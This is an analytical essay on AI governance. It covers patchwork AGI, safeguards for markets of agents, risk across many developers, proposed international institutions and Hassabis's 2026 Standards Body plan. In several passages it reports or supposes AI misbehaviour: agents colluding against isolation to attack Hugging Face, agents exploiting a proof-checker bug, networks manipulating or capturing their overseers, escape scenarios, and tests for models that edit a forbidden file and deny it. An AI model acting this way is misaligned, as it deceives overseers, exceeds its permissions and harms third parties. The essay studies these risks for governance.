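Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. In their example, one agent is assigned a financial report and asks a second to find company filings and market news. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. Together they can produce a report that none of them could have produced alone, and a large enough network might be able to complete nearly any mental task this way.

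The authors expect agents to specialise partly because of cost. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. Agents also differ in their tools and in their scaffolding, the software that guides a model through a task. Standard protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, let agents use each other's skills and tools. If connecting agents becomes cheap and easy, the network of agents could grow quickly.

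A network of agents might become an AGI gradually, or suddenly because of a better "orchestrator", the program that decides which agent does what. The change might also go unnoticed, because Legg's test for minimal AGI starts with a system that somebody has chosen to examine, and nobody owns a whole network or announces its release. To detect the change, Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups of agents that regularly solve problems their members can't solve alone, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores".

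The hypothesis is plausible, but some of its support has weakened because single models can now do more without a network. When the paper was written, most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The research organisation METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it could complete tasks of that length about half the time.

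Falling prices also weaken the argument from cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall at least fourfold each year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models might still be slightly cheaper, but the saving may not be worth the trouble of managing a dozen agents. The newest general models could remain expensive, though, which would keep specialised models in use.

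Other researchers expect a network too. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) describes intelligence "growing like a city" rather than as one enormous mind. Today's networks are a long way from that. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (November 2026) proposes that a true society of agents needs individual objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and sufficient scale and complexity, and finds that existing systems have only some of these.

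### How to govern a market of agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its "permeability" is how much the sandbox and the human economy can affect each other. A completely sealed sandbox would be safe but have no value, because nobody outside could use what the agents produced. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people often won't be able to supervise them in real time, so the safeguards have to be there from the start.

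Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. They hope that if one layer fails, another will catch the problem, which works only if the layers don't all fail for the same reason.

Suppose a company wants its agent to handle payments for other agents. The company registers the agent under a permanent identity tied to its own legal name and shows that authorised overseers can shut the agent down. It also deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. The market records every transaction in a log that nobody can secretly alter. If transactions suddenly and suspiciously speed up, a circuit breaker slows or stops the agents, much as a stock exchange halts trading in a crash. Investigators can then use the log to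 trace the cause, and the law determines who is liable.

The paper also proposes charging agents for harm they do to others. An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because it makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. An agent that added new, verifiable information would pay little. Safety checks benefit everyone, but only the agent that runs them pays for them, so a careless agent could undercut a careful one. To address this, the paper proposes a safety certificate that lets careful agents charge more.

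Tomašev and colleagues suggest that all this might make many agents easier to govern than "a singular AGI". Regulators would struggle to inspect the reasoning of one large system, but they could monitor messages and payments between smaller ones and block any that were dangerous. This is a good argument for having many systems, as long as the agents operate inside a market built for the purpose. But Tomašev and colleagues worry most that a patchwork AGI might emerge spontaneously, and if it does so on the open internet, it may be outside that market.

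Seeing the messages also doesn't guarantee understanding them. The paper concedes that a highly capable network could manipulate the people who approve its actions, or send them more requests than they could check. If a powerful group or the patchwork AGI itself captured the registry and the circuit breakers, it could disable these safeguards or use them as weapons, and might then control a whole market of a million systems. The paper recommends limits on how much power and computing any participant can accumulate, but acknowledges that many of its measures are not yet fully developed.

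*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports that caution. It introduces a companion report that lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including the stability of multi-agent systems. Some of these principles are well established, but those for multi-agent systems are still "an area of ongoing research".

### When many agents behave as one

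Human organisations need layers of managers because a chief executive can't talk to 100,000 employees, but Genewein and colleagues point out that an AGI chief executive more or less could. Its employees might also be copies of the same model, able to share what they learn almost immediately. So a million agents could act in a more unified way than any human company ever has.

This makes it hard even to count systems. Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything, and they allow a single system to consist of millions of running copies. For safety, it may be more useful to ask whether the agents share flaws and take orders from the same source. A million copies of one model provide very little of the protection people expect from many AGIs, because whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead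 the rest.

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how groups of agents behave. OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them had found a way to cooperate that OpenAI had not approved. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

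But agents do not always go along with the group. Genewein and colleagues, who cite such incidents in a revised version of their report, also describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents then began to expose the cheating without being told to, tried to alert the conference organisers and finally staged a boycott.

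The agents that objected had no way to punish the cheats or reach the humans running the experiment. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating with those powers. One case study can't show how often agents would object, especially when the stakes are higher. Still, it illustrates what checks and balances require, since having many agents helped only because some disagreed, and their disagreement achieved little without institutions to act on it.

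### The least careful developer

A simpler problem is that the combined risk from many projects can be high even if each developer is quite careful. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of a serious failure, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one serious failure is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a single project with the same standards.

In practice, some developers will be less careful than others. If nine developers each have a 1% chance of failure and the tenth has a 15% chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 22%. Making the nine perfectly safe would lower it only to 15%, while bringing the tenth down to 1% would lower it to just under 10%. This is why people say that the least careful developer sets the level of risk, though the other nine still add to it here.

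Race dynamics raise the total risk further, because a careless developer adds its own 15% and also gives the other nine a reason to become less careful. At Stanford, Hassabis called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which "a defector has some advantage" even though all the labs would be better off if none cut corners.

He told Axios at the Paris summit in February 2025 that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them. By the same arithmetic, agreement among most nations may not be enough. If nine of the ten developers are in countries that accept strict rules and the careless one is not, the risk is still at least 15%, unless those countries can keep the necessary chips or knowledge from the country outside the agreement.

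The first of two good objections to the 18% figure is that failures may not be independent. Labs hire each other's researchers and use similar methods, so a hidden flaw in one system may be present in all of them. In the extreme case, where either all ten fail or none does, the chance of at least one failure drops back to 2%, but if they do fail, nobody has a working system left to help with the damage.

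The other objection is that if one lab fails, the others might prevent a global catastrophe by containing the failure. If an AI escapes from one company and starts attacking hospitals, nine other companies can use their systems to defend the hospitals. This is probably the best safety argument for having many projects. But for ten developers to be as safe as one in this example, the others would have to contain about nine in ten serious failures. That seems possible for a slow-spreading computer attack but very optimistic for an engineered biological virus.

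The case for many projects is stronger when the danger comes from the people in charge. Suppose a single project has the same 2% chance of an accident, and that whoever controls it might also use AGI to seize power permanently. If ten developers would reliably prevent each other from doing this, one project is safer only if the chance of a seizure is below about 17%. The numbers are invented, and ten developers might well fail to restrain each other. But people who agree about the technical risks can still disagree about this choice because they trust governments and companies to different degrees.

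One way to reduce both dangers is to have a single project with several controllers. If five governments ran a joint laboratory and any of them could veto a dangerous step, they would avoid most of the race, and it would be harder for anyone to seize power. This combination is much of the appeal of a CERN for AI. But the vetoes could also stall the laboratory's work, and a government that lost patience could leave and start its own project with everything its scientists had learned.

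Hassabis's 2024 plan goes further, with people and countries eventually having their own AGIs. That would spread control widely, but the same arithmetic would then apply to owners instead of developers. If a million owners each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. The plan therefore depends heavily on the designs being safe even when owners are careless or malicious. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers have theoretical methods for keeping an AI from resisting correction or shutdown, but that turning these into practical guarantees for the largest models is still an open challenge. Even a perfect guarantee that an AGI would accept correction and shutdown would not stop its owner from telling it to do something terrible.

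## What international rules did they ask for between 2023 and early 2026?

Hassabis has asked since 2023 for rules that cover every country, because rules that bind only careful developers do little about the others. He has been much clearer about which existing institutions he would copy than about what the rules would require.

### The extinction statement and the climate comparison

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hassabis among the lab leaders who signed. Its *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Legg, Suleyman, who was then running a start-up called Inflection, and Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. Professors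 at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed too.

The signatories did not commit to any action. Someone could sign whether they wanted to ban AGI or thought it safest to build it before a less careful rival did. But a short, vague sentence suited the organisers' main aim, which was to show how many experts took the worst risks seriously.

In October 2023, a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Hassabis said the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) reported him saying that countries had taken too long to coordinate on the climate and that "we can’t afford the same delay with AI." IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that he wanted something like the Intergovernmental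 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and something like CERN. Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had recently argued for a panel like the IPCC.

The IPCC is an odd model for preventing delay. Its scientists review published research and report what is known about the climate, but they set no limits on emissions and cannot make any country act. The panel issued its first report in 1990, so governments had its findings for most of the years of delay that Hassabis complained about. A similar panel for AI would help governments that don't understand the danger, but it would do much less about those that understand it and want others to slow down first.

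### Four designs for an institution

In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues had set out a fuller range of options in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They described four possible institutions but did not claim these were the best ones, so the paper is not a list of Google's demands. Three of the 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, and most of the others at universities.

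The first is a Commission on Frontier AI, which would work much like the IPCC and address disagreement among experts. Two governments that disagree about whether a model could help somebody make a virus are unlikely to agree on how to test for it, and a respected scientific panel might settle the question. But research on the risks of advanced AI is thin, so the panel would have little to review. By comparison, 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote the IPCC's recent assessment, which drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Governments would probably also nominate the experts, and with so little established science to go on, the experts might simply repeat their governments' positions.

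An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance. It would be needed because an AI built in one country can do harm in all the others, yet each country is tempted to loosen its rules to attract companies. The precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization. Countries refuse to let aircraft into their airspace from places without its certification, which gives every government with an airline a strong reason to comply. Countries could likewise refuse to import AI systems from places that had not met the standards. This would put pressure on companies that want foreign customers, but not on secret military projects, which have nothing to sell.

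Ho and colleagues doubt that such an organisation could keep up, because international standards take years to negotiate and a year-old frontier model is already outdated and widely available. They also describe several levels of checking. Countries could report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, outsiders could review their laws, or inspectors could visit large data centres. Governments are least likely to accept the checks that would catch the most cheating.

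The third design, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or build advanced AI and give access to countries that cannot afford their own. It resembles Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries. The collaborative could also reward governments that accept the safety rules with access to excellent AI. But AI good enough to persuade a government to sign a treaty may also be dangerous, and the collaborative would be giving it to dozens of governments. Many of the poorest countries would also need better infrastructure and training before they could use it.

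Finally, an AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them plenty of computing power to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Everyone benefits from this research, so each company has a reason to let others pay for it. The project would need access to the companies' best models, and the companies would worry about theft. Ho and colleagues point out that outsiders can run many tests by sending questions to a model without holding a copy, and that those who need to study its inner workings could often use an older one. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the labs where their advice matters most, so Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold jobs in both places.

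Only the governance organisation could plausibly restrain an unwilling lab, and it depends most on governments agreeing to give up some control. The other three are easier to start and might make such an agreement more likely, by establishing the facts or offering something in return, but they could not replace it.

### CERN and the atomic inspectors

By April 2025 Hassabis was calling for an international AGI research centre like CERN and an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025). The proposed centre went further than Ho and colleagues' safety project, whose researchers would study how to make AI safe while companies kept building it. At Hassabis's centre, the world's scientists would work together on AGI itself.

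CERN grew out of the effort to rebuild European science after the Second World War. Leading physicists, including Niels Bohr, lobbied governments for a shared laboratory, which opened in 1954 under UNESCO's auspices, as Chatham House recounts. More than 20 member states now fund it. Sharing the cost made sense because particle accelerators are very expensive and discoveries such as the Higgs boson can't be sold.

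AI is expensive too, but companies expect large profits from it. They already employ most of the best researchers and own most of the computers, so governments would have to buy them out or force them to take part. CERN's founding treaty also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. An AGI laboratory could hardly publish everything it learned, because anyone could then build the same system without its precautions. A joint AGI laboratory would also need a monopoly, which is presumably why Hassabis wants inspectors as well. CERN doesn't need one, because it wouldn't have to skip safety tests to keep up if China built a bigger collider.

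The IAEA's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations to weapons. A government declares how much plutonium and enriched uranium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors then weigh and measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the declaration. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a shortfall of that size is a sign that something may be badly wrong.

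A trained AI model is a file of parameters, also called weights. A model with a trillion two-byte weights would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted files would not detect a theft. If a company publishes the weights, as Meta and DeepSeek have done, nobody can recall them. Hassabis told Axios at the Paris summit in February 2025 that Google was a "huge proponent" of open source, but he also asked how anyone could stop bad actors from using general-purpose technology for harm.

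Inspectors would do better to count chips, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of them, only a few countries make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Ho and colleagues think that inspectors might detect large training runs this way, and that automated monitoring could check what a run was doing without revealing a company's secrets.

The method works best on the first dangerous model and becomes less effective over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous model that costs $500 million to train today would cost $50 million in two years and $5 million in four, by which time inspectors would have to watch thousands of organisations instead of a handful. Chips are also harder to judge than plutonium, because the same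 data centre can train a medical model one week and a cyber-weapon the next.

An AI inspectorate would also need to start with much less delay than the IAEA did, preferably before the danger became obvious. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006, after expelling the agency's inspectors and leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis said AGI could be five to eight years away, according to IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026).

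### Who would decide what AGI is for?

Hassabis also told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, that there should be international standards on how developers build AGI systems, what designs and goals they give them, and how people deploy and use them. Neither the scientists building AGI at a joint laboratory nor the inspectors looking for rival projects would have the authority to decide what people may do with it.

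The United Nations is the obvious place to argue about that, since nearly every country belongs to it. In a speech on the United Nations website, Secretary-General António Guterres offered it as an "inclusive, transparent and effective platform". The General Assembly gives every country one vote, but most of its resolutions are not binding. The Security Council can issue binding orders, though any of its five permanent members can veto them, including the United States and China, which lead in AI.

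If a joint laboratory built an AGI and one government asked to use it to design weapons, a General Assembly vote against this would only be advisory. A Security Council vote would fail if that government or a close ally had a veto. In practice, whoever ran the computers would decide, which Hassabis's institutions are supposed to prevent. A new body could have different voting rules, but the strongest countries would have to agree to rules under which they might be outvoted.

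### What "minimum standards" would contain

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis about a pause. He again described his long-held dream of scientists collaborating as AGI approached, and also spoke of "minimum standards" for the whole world. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces this answer from Robert Wright's newsletter. In February, at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, he argued that AI would cross borders and that some of its risks would need international cooperation (CEOInterviews, *Demis Hassabis on international cooperation*).

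Minimum standards are a much smaller request than a CERN for AGI. Companies could keep competing and keep their models to themselves, provided they all met the same basic requirements. The standards would also restrain the least careful developers, who add the most risk. In the earlier example of nine careful developers and a careless tenth, a common standard that cut the tenth developer's chance of a serious failure from 15% to 5% would lower the total risk from about 22% to 13%, even if the other nine changed nothing. But the nine might relax their own precautions, since a lab under pressure to release a model might treat the minimum as all that anyone could reasonably expect of it.

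The phrase is still mostly undefined. The list that Hassabis gave Perrigo covers design, goals, deployment and use, which is nearly everything about an AI system, and he did not say what would count as acceptable under any of them. For example, a standard might bar companies from releasing a model until outsiders have tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. Governments would still have to agree on which models need the test, how much help is too much, and what to do about a country whose companies skip it, and negotiations usually fail over these questions.

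Hassabis also wants rules that can change. At a festival in London in June 2025 he called for "smart, adaptable regulation", according to ABS-CBN's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'*. Adaptable rules suit a technology that changes every few months, but countries trust international agreements partly because they are hard to change. A treaty could address this by fixing the duty to test and letting a technical committee update the tests. That committee would have a great deal of power, and governments would fight over who sat on it.

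### What governments agreed to

Four summits gave governments a chance to agree on some of this. At Bletchley in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should work together to understand it. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* considers Bletchley unusual because it took seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that companies would build AGI. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors. The report is the closest anyone has come to the IPCC-like panel Hassabis had asked for, though the United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel.

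At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what level of risk would make them hold back a model. Each company chose its own level, so the promises did not set a common minimum standard. One company could decide to stop when its model might help a trained biologist make a weapon, and another only when it might help a beginner. The promises were also voluntary, so no court or regulator could enforce them.

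In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, France and India, called for better coordination on AI governance, as The Star reported in *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector". The British government objected that the text was too vague about global governance and national security. The countries that signed took on no enforceable duties, as critics pointed out before the summit ended.

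The Delhi summit a year later was much bigger, with tens of thousands of delegates from more than a hundred countries, according to Krishnan (2026) in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*. The focus of the meetings had also moved from existential danger at Bletchley to AI's practical effects, as Singh describes in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India collection about the summit. That change is reasonable for the many countries without a frontier lab, which have more immediate worries about jobs and access. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, called for global standards but turned straight to deepfakes and fabricated content, according to his official website, PMIndia. Hassabis asked for more research on AI's threats, while the American delegation said it opposed global governance of AI altogether, as *AI Impact Summit Highlights Calls for Research and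 Regulation* reports.

After four summits, there was no joint laboratory, inspectorate or binding safety standard. The scientific review was real progress, but it was the least demanding of the leaders' requests.

### Why Hassabis thinks cooperation is hard

Hassabis usually blames geopolitics. At the London festival he said that many countries were researching AI or hosting its data centres, so nothing would be meaningful without international cooperation, which looked "quite difficult" in the present climate. Earlier, in Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025), he had suggested that countries racing to keep others from gaining a technological edge could make choices that harm humanity as a whole.

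Ho and colleagues add reasons that would apply even between fairly friendly governments. A country that signs a strict agreement has to worry that another will cheat in secret and that foreign inspectors will steal its secrets while checking its compliance. Negotiators eventually agreed on inspections for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. AI resembles biology in that a small group can do dangerous work with equipment that has many innocent uses.

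By 2025 Hassabis was also using the climate comparison differently. He had used it in 2023 as a warning to act sooner, but in Paris he used it as evidence that countries might not act at all, telling Axios, "Just look at climate." Two months later he told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action to come quickly enough to do much about climate change, and that new technology, including AI, would have to solve it.

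This may be right about the climate, but it is bad news for AI safety. If somebody invents a source of clean energy cheaper than coal, countries will adopt it without a treaty because it saves them money. A safety measure that delays a model by two months costs money, so each lab has a reason to wait for the others. Research could make some precautions cheap enough for labs to adopt on their own, which is a good argument for the AI Safety Project, but the expensive ones would still need an agreement.

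China signed the declarations at Bletchley and in Paris, so reading "geopolitics" as a polite word for China does not fit the summits very well. The United States, where Google is based, and Britain, where DeepMind is based, refused to sign in Paris. The declarations were not binding, so China's signatures are little evidence of whether it would let inspectors into its data centres. But an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the frontier labs, including Google's. In July 2026, Hassabis turned to Washington first and called for a US-led watchdog in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

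## How would the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 work?

Hassabis proposed the plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a personal essay published on 14 July 2026. He had been asking for international rules for three years, but this plan needed only one government to start it. He wanted the United States to create a Standards Body that would test the most capable AI models before their release, and he hoped other countries would then agree on shared standards.

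Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who writes about AI governance, had already proposed a similar body in April. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Google published its own version in June. So Hassabis was endorsing a design that his employer already favoured.

### One model's path through the tests

Suppose an American company finishes training a model called Kestrel in 2027. The Standards Body has chosen a set of benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and a threshold score for each. Kestrel beats the thresholds, so it counts as "Frontier-class" and its maker as a Frontier Lab. The body encourages Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, keep their computers secure, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

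The company plans to release Kestrel on 1 June and shares it with the body in early May. Hassabis wants the tests to cover cyber-security, biological threats and other high-risk subjects, but he leaves the procedures to the body. Testers might ask Kestrel to break into a copy of a hospital's network, or measure how much it helps a novice plan a dangerous experiment. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with tests that involve national security.

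Other tests would check for deception and attempts to get around safety controls. Testers could tell Kestrel to repair a program without changing a certain file, make the repair almost impossible under that rule, and see whether Kestrel changes the file and then denies it. Hassabis also wants models to produce reasoning that people can read, which would help testers spot a plan to break the rule or lie about it.

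At first the body would consult the labs when designing its tests. But a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, so the body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret. It would update them perhaps every three months and drop any that had become too easy.

If Kestrel does badly in the scheme's opening stage, when labs share their models voluntarily, the company could release it anyway. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", Hassabis writes, the United States could quickly make passing them a condition of entry to its market. The company would then have to fix Kestrel or sell it elsewhere. It would also have to work with the body on any critical weakness found after the release.

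Hassabis's plan asks labs to hand over models "up to 30 days" before release. Because 30 days is the maximum, a lab that handed over a model three days before release would still comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, instead described the plan as asking for models at least 30 days before release.

Even a full month of testing can miss rare failures. Suppose testers ask Kestrel for help with a weapon 300 times and it refuses every time. A 1% failure rate would be disastrous in a model with millions of users, but a model with that rate would still pass this test about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05.

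### Which models would count

Hassabis would exempt any model below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities. He also wants the body to update the thresholds regularly to keep pace with AI's progress. If the body raises them, a start-up might be able to build a model as capable as Kestrel by 2029 and skip the tests, even though that model would be as useful to a terrorist as Kestrel was in 2027. If the body keeps them the same, it might have to test hundreds of cheap models.

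Raising the threshold would be easier to justify for hacking than for biology, because defenders would have had two years to fix their software, while no update can protect people from a new virus.

Thomas would start with a simpler threshold, based on the amount of computing used in training. He suggests 10²⁶ operations, which only a handful of models now reach. By the formula in the discussion of Chinchilla, a model with a trillion parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A company knows how much computing it will use before training begins, so a regulator could step in early. But the threshold doesn't measure what a model can do, and a lab with better methods could build a dangerous model below it. Thomas therefore wants the government to eventually replace it with a test of capabilities.

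The body's most drastic power would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs "if deemed necessary". Hassabis does not explain who would decide whether a slowdown was necessary, or what would happen to a lab that refused. Companies that agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, and Thomas thinks Congress would have to grant an exception for cooperation on safety.

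### How FINRA regulates brokers

Hassabis modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by fees from its members. It writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and settles disputes. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

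Suppose a brokerage sells risky funds to pensioners who asked for safe ones. FINRA can investigate the firm and fine it. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, but it can't escape by resigning, because membership is compulsory and the rules have the force of law. The SEC can add to FINRA's rules or delete them, so brokers can't simply write easier rules for themselves.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Hassabis told Axios that he also wanted an independent majority, with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Thomas would rather have governors with judgment and political skill, more like activist investors than eminent academics. He is probably right, because the body can hire engineers to explain a model to the board, but it needs governors willing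 to tell Google that it has failed.

The main reason for using industry money is the cost of those engineers. Thomas estimates that a good one earns roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 200 would cost about $200 million a year, not including computing costs. Congress does not let ordinary government agencies pay salaries that high.

FINRA's record is not very encouraging. Elizabeth Warren, a US senator, has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, which thought at least 13 deserved the label.

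Kahn reports all these criticisms, but none of them shows that a government agency would have done better with the same brokers. SLCG also works for law firms that handle securities disputes, so it is not neutral. Still, the complaints all suggest leniency, which would matter more in AI. A regulator that is too lenient with brokers can learn from customers' complaints and raise its fines the next year, but it may not get the chance to correct its mistake if the danger is an engineered virus.

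Participation in the proposed body would also be voluntary for Frontier Labs at first. Brokers must belong to FINRA, and that requirement gives FINRA most of its power. Until participation became mandatory, the proposed body would be more like a testing service than a regulator.

### Why he published it in July

In June, when Anthropic released a powerful model called Fable 5, the Trump administration's Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating with officials, who had no established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

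Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". But he had been working on the plan for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), and he also gave a safety reason for publishing it. He considered Mythos, another Anthropic model, a "warning shot" because it was so good at hacking, and he feared that models might pose similar dangers in biology within a couple of years.

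Google was holding its own talks with the government about new models, and Hassabis said that doing this "in an ad hoc fashion" was not sustainable. The plan would clearly help Google, which could schedule a release around a 30-day test but not around a sudden government order. Predictable rules would also help every other lab, and the public would get tests that did not depend on what officials wanted that week, so the benefit to Google is not a reason to oppose the plan.

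### The reception, and Amodei's alternative

Altman called the plan "thoughtful", and Musk, who had once feared that DeepMind would rule the world, called it a good starting point for discussion. Suleyman and his boss, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Even David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought it was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

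Such wide support made the plan politically realistic, but the labs could easily praise it because its first stage requires so little of them. Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, along with independent audits of the companies. Hassabis's essay gives the order of the steps but no dates, and it leaves open who decides whether the tests work well enough to move on. If the labs have much say in that decision, they could keep the voluntary stage going for as long as they like.

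Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models from the start, and had suggested an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration. Hassabis, who considers Amodei a friend and had discussed the plan with him, called their ideas "very compatible". They agree that somebody should be able to keep a dangerous model off the market, but Hassabis would begin with a private body that labs could ignore.

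Thomas makes the best case for Hassabis's side. Congress could give a government agency high salaries, industry funding and freedom from slow procedures, but it has given this combination only to supervised private bodies. The president can also now fire the heads of independent agencies at will. A private board whose members he cannot remove might be better protected from politics, and less likely to approve a model because its maker is on good terms with the White House.

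But this works only if the supervising agency does its job. Thomas would let the agency order the body to write a rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body failed to. He would also let the agency punish companies directly when the body did not. If the agency had these powers, there would be little reason to prefer either his design or Amodei's. The greater risk is that the labs would get the private body soon and the government supervisor much later, or never.

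### Can the labs pay for their own examiner?

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. That arrangement undermined public trust when the crisis came. They also warn that an independent majority on the board may not be enough, because its members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

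The comparison with rating agencies is a little unfair to Hassabis. Issuers could choose among several agencies, which gave each agency a reason to be generous, but labs would have only one Standards Body. The worry is more serious while participation is voluntary. If five labs each pay a fifth of the budget and one threatens to leave after a harsh report, the body has to consider whether it could survive the loss.

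Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, including those who use foreign models. No single developer would then have much influence over the budget. Nguyen and colleagues would use neutral money to pay for the people who define "safe", have the labs pay for shared testing equipment, and have separate public-interest organisations carry out the tests. Both ideas improve on Hassabis's essay, in which he says only that most of the money would probably come from industry.

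Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every lab's best model would also be an extremely attractive target for foreign spies. FINRA holds nothing comparable. The researchers want secrecy rules from the first day, with public ratings, detailed findings shared only with the lab, and classified reports on the most dangerous capabilities.

### Why would China obey an American body?

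ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that the only reason Hassabis gives foreign companies to submit to the tests is access to American customers. That is a strong reason for a company that wants to sell to American banks. Other countries might also follow the results voluntarily, as many already do with the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions on medicines. But as Kahn objects, military models would escape this pressure, as they would the import ban that Ho and colleagues considered.

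The month before the essay appeared, China called for a global AI organisation open to all countries and not led by the United States. Thomas thinks foreign companies should have to follow the American body's rules without a vote on them, because its testers would handle secrets and Congress would never let a Chinese company examine how well Mythos can hack. Foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges on similar terms. This arrangement is sensible for a national regulator, but it is a poor opening offer to China, which Hassabis eventually wants as a partner.

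America's allies may be reluctant too. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would accept an American body with industry funding as the judge of international standards, and they would reserve seats on it for allied governments. Google's June paper proposes a different long-term arrangement, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. That could work well between the United States and Britain, which already has a testing institute, but Washington seems very unlikely to accept China's approval of a Chinese model.

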